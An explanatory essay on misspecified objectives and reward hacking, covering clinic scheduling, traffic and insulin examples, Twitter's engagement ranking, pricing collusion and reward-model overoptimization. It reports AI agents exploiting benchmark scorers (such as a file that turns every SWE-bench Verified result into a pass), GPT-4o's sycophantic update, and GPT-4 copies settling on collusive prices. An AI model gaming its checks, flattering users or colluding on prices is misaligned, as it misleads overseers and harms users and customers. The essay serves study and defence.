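A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison. If the clinic phones 500 patients chosen at random and texts another 500, each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other. The margin of error on a ten-point gain would fall from about eight points to five, and receptionists' hunches about who forgets could not distort the result.

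Trials are hardest to run where mistakes do the most harm. The dexmedetomidine study describes it as neither feasible nor ethical to use an unproven model in intensive care before thorough testing on past data, although its own past data could not settle whether the model worked. Some systems are also hard to randomise by patient. An ambulance sent to someone in one group is unavailable to someone in the other, so the service would have to randomise whole days or districts. A trial also tests only the policy in use at the time, and a system that keeps learning may be using a different one a year later.

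Without trials, people can easily read too much into estimates from records. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for starting the drug vasopressin from the records of 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. CHEST Physician presented the benefit as established in its headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, but acknowledged in the article that no randomised trial has identified an ideal strategy for starting the drug.

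Simulation lets evaluators try any policy without risk to patients, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. Gottesman and colleagues used a model built from their sepsis records to estimate the value of the learned policy. About 21% of the real patients had died, yet the estimate was so high that it implied no deaths. Optimisation makes such errors more likely, because a search for high scores favours policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which simulates sepsis patients with a generative model, argues that neither simulation nor reweighting is enough alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either. That seems right as long as the two don't share a flaw, such as a missing measure of how ill each patient was.

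Evaluators can also measure something that the system was not built to increase. The clinic could count patients sent home, or ask a random sample of them each month whether they got the care they needed. Of the three approaches, only this one tests whether the objective is the right one. A system that filled the day with healthy people would pass a trial that measured only attendance.

An independent measure can still mislead if evaluators don't also make a fair comparison. Several studies plotted deaths against the gap between the dose a program recommended and the dose doctors gave. Deaths were lowest where the two agreed, which seemed to favour the program. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody, and got similar curves. The curves arose mostly because sicker patients receive larger doses. Independent measures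 are also often slow or expensive, and they stop being independent once managers use them to choose systems.

### When the test is also the target

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with an automatic scorer. Developers use benchmark scores to compare agents and to decide which to release, so the score is both evidence of ability and something they try to raise. Scores can be weak evidence even when nobody games them. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

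Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, investigated how high a system could score on a benchmark without any of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They built BenchJack, an auditing tool that runs on a coding agent. It maps how a benchmark's scoring works, searches for eight known types of flaw, then writes an exploit to get the highest possible score without solving the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an agent taking the test.

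BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. It found 219 flaws and produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks. The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Many of the flaws affected only one task, and some would be harmless unless combined with others, but a single flaw in the basic design could expose a whole benchmark.

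SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software faults, had a flaw that let agents change their own scores. The scorer ran its tests in the same container as the agent's code and accepted the results without checking them, so an agent could add a short file that changed every result to a pass. A weather forecaster can't do this, because forecasting rain doesn't change the reading on the rain gauge. A scoring formula such as Brier's can make honesty a forecaster's best strategy, but no formula protects a scorer whose inputs the agent can rewrite.

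Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of capable agents pass a benchmark and only 2% of incapable ones do. A capable agent is then 40 times as likely to pass as an incapable one. If developers keep adjusting their agents to raise the score, and half of the incapable ones learn to pass by exploiting the scorer, a capable agent is only 1.6 times as likely to pass. The average score has gone up and the tasks have not changed, but a pass is now much weaker evidence of capability.

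BenchJack had instructions to look for exploits, so its results measure how exploitable the benchmarks are rather than how often ordinary models cheat.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions from scratch, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, remained highly exploitable. If the researchers had rerun only the old exploits, the patches would have looked almost completely successful.

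The researchers put the four more securely designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) through up to three rounds of attack and repair. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, where BenchJack could find no further exploit. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so a different attacker might still find one. For the riskier designs, such as those that run the agent and the scorer in the same process, they concluded that patches would not be enough and that designers would have to separate the two.

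## How do stated objectives come to be wrong?

People who choose a wrong objective usually don't know it is wrong. They pick a score expecting a system to raise it in one way, and the system finds another. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes misspecified rewards partly to false beliefs about the system and partly to how hard it is to work out what behaviour a score will favour. The clinic's managers, for example, could know that some patients stay away and still not realise that counting filled slots favours 30 bookings over 22.

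### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort these errors into three kinds and illustrate each with traffic.

*Misweighting* means the objective includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses acceleration as its measure of emissions. If acceleration gets too little weight, a system that controls cars will burn extra fuel to save a few seconds.

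*Ontological misspecification* means that the objective measures the wrong concept. A city could define congestion as long commutes or as low average speed, which sound interchangeable. In a simulation of cars joining a motorway, Pan and colleagues rewarded a program for average speed when the aim was short commutes. Some versions of the program stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down to let them in.

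Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. In a hypothetical example, 20 cars each have ten miles to go. If one of them merges from the slip road, all 20 travel at 50 mph and take 12 minutes. If it waits on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 60 mph and take 10 minutes. Average speed is then 57 mph instead of 50, even with the stationary car counted as zero. But if the waiting car's journey takes more than 50 minutes, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

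A *scope* error occurs when the objective covers only part of what matters. A city that can't afford to monitor every road might measure speeds only on its main roads, and a system could then raise the score by pushing congestion onto local streets. An objective can also leave out a period of time or a group of people. A clinic that counts only today's filled appointment slots misses the patients who stop coming next month because staff sent them home.

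Whether an objective is wrong can depend on whose goal counts. Pan and colleagues also trained programs to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a medical measure of risk as the objective. The larger programs reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than the smaller ones did, but they used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger programs' treatment cost more overall. A patient who struggles to afford insulin might therefore say the objective measures the wrong concept, even though a doctor might consider it exactly right.

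### Four design choices in reinforcement learning

The reward formula is only one possible source of error. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, identifies four design choices that create risks in reinforcement learning. Its running example is self-driving cars.

**The time horizon** is how far ahead the system plans. A self-driving car with a very short horizon may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. A car with a very long horizon may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles away.

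The reward is often a proxy, and useful feedback may be rare. A car that earns a reward only for finishing a trip without an accident learns nothing during the trip, so designers add intermediate rewards, each of which can introduce a new error. In Gilbert and colleagues' example, an agent that should find its way through a maze is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and learns to go around the maze. They suggest removing parts of the reward one at a time to find out which part causes the behaviour.

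**Discarding information** limits what the system can respond to. Designers leave out some inputs to make learning faster or more reliable. Gilbert and colleagues cite Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, whereas Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors. They object that Tesla did not document how the change affected things like following distance, so outsiders could not judge it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives a more extreme example, a car whose sensors cover only the road surface. Even with a huge penalty for hitting people in its reward, the car would not detect them stepping off the kerb, which shifts the burden of safety onto pedestrians.

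**Training several agents together** makes each one's best action depend on what the others do. Gilbert and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars of market value. A firm that tested its own algorithm in isolation might have found nothing wrong.

Gilbert and colleagues give the risks of these choices less intuitive names. For example, they call the danger of discarded information "regulatory capture", because a dominant company's choice of sensors could determine how public streets work. Economists normally use that term for a regulator that serves the industry it oversees.

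### Twitter's engagement ranking

Twitter, now X, is a deployed system whose objective outsiders have seen. In 2023 it published the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds, the first time a major platform had done so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Models estimated the probability of each kind of engagement, such as a like, a repost or a reply. The ranker then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

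score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X's feed algorithm predicts how likely a user is to like or reply to a post, and X chooses what to promote by weighting those predictions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and a more provocative post has a 2% chance of each. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the posts score 0.105 and 0.04, so the first ranks higher. If replies have a weight of 27 instead, the posts score 0.235 and 0.56, so the provocative one ranks higher. Twitter kept these weights outside the code it released because it changed them often, so a reviewer who read only the code would have missed the objective.

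In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

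Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Reading the engagement-ranked tweets also left them feeling worse about the political group they opposed. An earlier version of the study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, gives percentages for the political tweets:

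| Share of political tweets that | Engagement ranking | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| expressed hostility to an opposing group | 46% | 38% |
| came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The last two rows count against the popular idea that such ranking hides opposing views.

The ranking worked by its own measure, since Twitter's internal experiments had found that it kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did. But if the goal was to show people what they value, engagement was, in Pan and colleagues' terms, the wrong concept.

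The weights may have been wrong as well. Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 American users professed in autumn 2024 with the values expressed in posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed broadly matched their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but posts that the ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively with them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. A heavy weight on replies could therefore explain the mismatch, though the researchers have not tested this causally. In a replication, the mismatch persisted for Democrats, but the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

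Rewriting the objective helps but can introduce a different error. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's tweets, about 20 per person, by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed had less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result.

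In a more direct test, researchers compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and their own ranking over two months (Northwestern University, 2026). Their ranking gave less prominence to people who post extremely often, demoted toxic posts and favoured constructive ones. It reduced exposure to toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

The Twitter audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It measured reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X released code in January 2026 for a new ranker built on the architecture of Grok, a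 language model, so the 2023 weights are now mainly of historical interest.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem when it gave user approval a larger role in training. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

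OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain how that could happen:

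r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here r is the reward for an answer, q is how good the answer really is, and s is some other feature that people reward, such as flattery. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the reward reflects real quality. With invented values for two answers to the same question:

| Answer | Quality (q) | Flattery (s) | Reward if α = 0.8 | Reward if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
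| Candid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The preferred answer switches when α falls below about 0.64, although neither answer has changed. A team could therefore add a signal that looks useful by itself and still make the model more likely to flatter users.

OpenAI's review did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are close to what the new reward signal encouraged, so the good results were weak evidence that the signal was sound.

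OpenAI's explanations involve all three kinds of misspecification. The balance between signals concerns their weights, and approval was a proxy for a different concept, helpfulness. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is an error of scope. OpenAI made several changes in the same update and called its account an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed.

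People also disagree about whether to use such data at all. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers even thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right if the company used thumbs-down ratings to find faults and kept user approval out of the reward.

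### Pricing algorithms

The sycophantic update embarrassed the company that released it. A pricing algorithm can do harm while giving its owner exactly what the owner wanted.

Suppose two petrol stations buy fuel at €1.50 a litre. If both charge €1.55, each sells 1,000 litres a day and earns €50. If both charge €1.65, each sells 900 litres and earns €135. A station that drops to €1.60 while its rival stays at €1.65 sells 1,600 litres and earns €160, but the rival retaliates the next day and both end up charging €1.55. Undercutting therefore earns €210 over two days, while staying at €1.65 earns €270. A program that plans one day ahead will undercut, but one that plans two days ahead has a reason to keep the price high, even without any agreement between the stations.

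Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn this for themselves. They had simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each program could see the previous round's prices, and its reward was its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome with

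Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N the profit under normal competition and π_M the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. In the petrol example, a value of 0.8 would mean that each station earned €118 a day instead of €50.

When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and few firms could tolerate that much trial and error in a real market.

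Evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to rivals. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted, but did not change if only one had.

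If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. However, the researchers could not see the algorithms or their objectives, and the result depends on whether they identified the adopters correctly.

Language models may not need long training to arrive at collusive prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. They instructed the models to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A phrase that looks like harmless advice can therefore act as part of the objective.

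### Failing the owner and harming others

Each of these pricing systems had an objective that suited its owner. The firm wanted profit, and the system increased it. The extra profit came from customers, whose losses did not count in the reward. The Center for Human-Compatible AI makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, that the reward will not include the harm a system does to the world outside the task its designers specified.

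If an objective works against its owner's interests, the owner needs better measurement and testing and has a reason to pay for them. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because it made the company's own product worse. But if an objective serves its owner at other people's expense, stating the owner's goal more precisely could increase the harm. A pricing program with a longer horizon and better data, for example, might sustain high prices more reliably. Someone else has to correct for that harm, such as through a regulatory limit, a tax or a ban, and competition law has to settle what firms may let their algorithms learn.

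The German results also suggest that inspectors need to look at the whole market. In two-station markets, adopting such software had no measurable effect on margins until both stations had done so, so testing either system alone could miss the problem.

Twitter's ranking could belong under either heading. If the company wanted to show people what they value, the objective did not achieve that, at least on politics. But as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, which gives them a reason to promote whatever keeps people looking. On that view, the objective served the company and left users worse off. The interests of the company and its users may conflict less than this implies. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which demoting hostile posts did not reduce how often people liked and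 shared, and some platforms have found that using survey answers in their rankings helps retain users.

### When an imperfect measure is still the better choice

People who rank posts, book patients or set doses by judgement alone also make mistakes, so a faulty objective has to be compared with the human judgement that would replace it. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies of expert predictions, such as how students would later perform. Simple formulas often did better than the experts, even when the formulas weighted every factor equally. An objective with the wrong weights may therefore do better than an experienced person whose weights change from day to day.

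In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) count a system that optimises a proxy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. That policy could be whatever people were doing before.

Some errors are harmless. Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty objectives in four simulations, and the true reward fell for five of the nine. In one of the harmless cases, they rewarded a program for staying alive in a video game while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game's score. The more capable programs shot less but survived much longer, and they earned points for the distance they covered. Users rated even Twitter's ranking slightly better overall than a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues would keep engagement data as one signal among others, since platforms have far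 less survey data.

Dawes's finding supports optimising systems only to a limited extent. His formulas predicted outcomes for people who were not trying to raise their scores, and no program was searching for cases where the formula differed from the truth. People using their judgement can also notice things that nobody thought to measure. In the GPT-4o case, some testers correctly felt that something was off, but misleading measurements outweighed their judgement.

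## Why can a small error in the objective do great harm?

A slightly wrong objective can work well when a system compares a handful of options but badly when it compares thousands, because the system is then under more *optimisation pressure*, which means it searches harder for high scores. A system that searches hard tends to pick options whose scores are badly wrong, and it can also drain resources from whatever the objective leaves out.

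### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose a hospital tests 100 scheduling rules in a simulator. Unknown to the managers, every rule is as good as the current one, so the true gain from each is zero. The simulator's estimates of the gains contain random errors, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. These errors roughly cancel out across all 100 rules, but the managers adopt only the rule with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 2.5 points, so the managers expect a gain of about that size from a rule that produces none.

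Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, and the bias comes from choosing the highest.

Usually some rules are better than others. If true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates vary with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, and the winning rule scores about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winning score is luck and the rule is worth about 1.8. The managers will be disappointed, but they have still done much better than by choosing at random, and with errors like these, searching harder continues to improve the result.

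### Rare, very large errors

The result changes if one estimate in 100 is badly wrong, perhaps because the simulator mishandles some unusual rules. Suppose each fault adds between 0 and 1,000 points to a rule's estimate, with every amount equally likely regardless of the rule's true worth. About ten of 1,000 rules will have the fault, and the rule with the highest estimate will be the one with the largest error.

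| Rules compared | Winner's score, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, one estimate in 100 badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With the faulty simulator, the hospital gains the most, about 1.1 points, when it compares twenty-odd rules. When it compares 1,000 rules, it gains nothing, although 99% of the estimates are as good as before.

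El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the general case in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options weakens as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors rare but not negligibly so, the correlation can turn negative. This is because a good true value may have helped an option score just above the cut-off, but only a huge error could have produced a score far above it.

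How selectively a proxy can safely be used depends on the kind of error it has. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formulas, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal would remain informative even when someone picks the top one in 50 billion, if its errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law, it could be counterproductive to be choosier than the top 14%. With power-law errors and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. People usually justify a proxy by its high correlation with the goal in past data, but that correlation doesn't show which kind of error the proxy has.

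Language models trained on human approval face the same issue. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that if the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but this failure is a real possibility with future ones.

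### Goodhart's law

These results quantify a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces a later rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

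Taken literally, that claim is too sweeping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it harms the goal. Neither applies at any realistic scale in the hospital example with ordinary errors.

The harm in all the examples so far is limited. As long as the errors are unrelated to true value, choosing the top scorer can waste effort but does no worse, on average, than choosing at random. It does worse only if pursuing high scores works against the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the largest errors, and the harm is unlimited even though the average error is zero. Scarce resources can create a similar link between high scores and bad results.

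### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system whose objective covers only part of what people value. They assume that:

- people value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better;
- resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
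- the proxy counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those;
- the system goes on changing the world, within its resources, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, which therefore had not yet reached its maximum.

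Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. The levels below are invented to fit that limit, and no attribute can fall below zero.

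| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Final | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, true value rises with the proxy, from 16 to 20, but by the time the proxy reaches 14, that whole gain has been lost. The last step raises the proxy by only 1% and lowers true value by nearly 12%, because the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being for slightly more revenue and engagement. An operator watching the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

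The objective can also omit something about how a system works, such as whether it reasons honestly. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Honest reasoning, like diversity in the feed, then takes effort without improving the score.

### When does leaving something out make things worse?

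An attribute can reach its minimum without causing disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a mathematical condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any such proxy will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

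The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. He considers a world with two valuable things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness raises happiness to about 4.25 and leaves beauty at zero.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A world that starts with 3 of each attribute falls from a true value of 6 to 4.25, while one that starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one is harmed and the other benefits. The conclusion that harm follows depends largely on the proviso about how low an attribute can fall.

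Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. Neth rescales the value in his example so that it has both a lower and an upper limit. Compactness then no longer holds, but optimising the proxy still leads to the same lopsided result.

He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, in which case optimising the proxy misses that state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each meets Actual Balance, but the one that starts with 2 of each does not.

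Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness because people can debate whether the objective ignores something whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. For a hospital, patients' trust might qualify. The condition guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The content feed's value fell from 16 to 14.14 even though the feed doesn't meet the condition. With no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.77, it would be worth 17.3, so gains elsewhere could make up for the complete loss of diversity.

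Some omissions are harmless. In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, limited resources mean that x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. Each unit of resources does more good when spent on y, so maximising the proxy also maximises true value.

These results all describe where the process ends, not how soon the damage begins. They also leave out uncertainty and outside events. Neth acknowledges both limits.

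### How good would a proxy have to be?

One response is to require a proxy that is *unhackable* in the strict sense from the first section, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that very few proxies meet this requirement. If a system may choose any policy, including policies that pick actions at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

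The clinic from the first section shows why randomness matters. Its true measure was filled slots minus patients turned away, and filled slots alone were a safe proxy as long as the clinic could book only 20, 21 or 22 patients. They stop being safe once the system may vary its bookings from day to day:

| Policy | Average filled slots (proxy) | Average true measure |
|---|---|---|
| Always book 21 | 18.79 | 18.68 |
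| Book 22 on two days in three, otherwise 20 | 18.91 | 18.62 |

The mixed policy fills more slots but is worse for patients and staff. A mixture's average results, on both the proxy and the goal, are weighted averages of the results of the policies it combines. A system that can mix policies can therefore nearly always find a mixture that does better on the proxy and worse on the goal.

A standard that almost every proxy fails can't separate dangerous proxies from tolerable ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and others. Like the test that Liu and colleagues use, it depends on whether optimising the proxy does worse than a reference policy, such as current practice. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy.

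By this test, the clinic's mixed policy is harmless, because it scores higher on the true measure than the old practice of booking 20, which scores 18. Booking 30 scores only 13, so the proxy fails once that option is available. The clinic could not have predicted this failure from the correlation in its old records. With 20 bookings it never turns anybody away, so filled slots and the true measure agree perfectly in those records.

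### Optimising a learned proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxy and gold models. The gold score, their measure of true quality, at first rose with the proxy score, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

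For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far training has moved a model from its original behaviour. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance it is back to zero.

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers produced the same pattern as reinforcement learning, but after a smaller shift in behaviour. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model to exploit.

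Gao and colleagues could not state a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If a person or model has compared M pairs of answers, and training may shift the model by a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

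Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula models the task as choosing among random draws from a normal distribution, much like the hospital's choice among scheduling rules. Picking the best of 100 corresponds to K of about 3.6, which caps the gain at 2.7 standard deviations. Someone choosing with perfect information would gain about 2.5 standard deviations.

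Once K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation can't add to the maximum gain and may reduce what the model achieves. Logarithms grow slowly, so if the maximum gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. When Aouad and colleagues ran experiments over that range, curves of this shape explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score.

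In both sets of experiments, another model supplied the "true" reward. Aouad and colleagues propose testing with human preferences as a next step. People's judgements may contain stranger errors than the simulated noise.

### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that if true quality rises and then falls as a system is optimised, nobody can know beforehand where the peak is and stop there. Training never fully achieves the stated objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the training process finds only approximate solutions. The objective also never fully captures what its designers intended. Without a mathematical description of these two gaps combined, nobody can tell a harmless gap from one that becomes harmful under optimisation pressure. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a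 principled limit on optimisation, and that without one such systems are liable to escape human control.

The hospital example supports their central claim. With one bad estimate in 100, the best number of rules to compare was twenty-odd. With one in 1,000, it would be about 140. If the managers checked 100 estimates, they would find nothing badly wrong 90% of the time at the lower fault rate and 37% of the time at the higher one, so a clean result would not tell them when to stop comparing rules. The formula from Gao and colleagues is also sensitive to small changes. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5.

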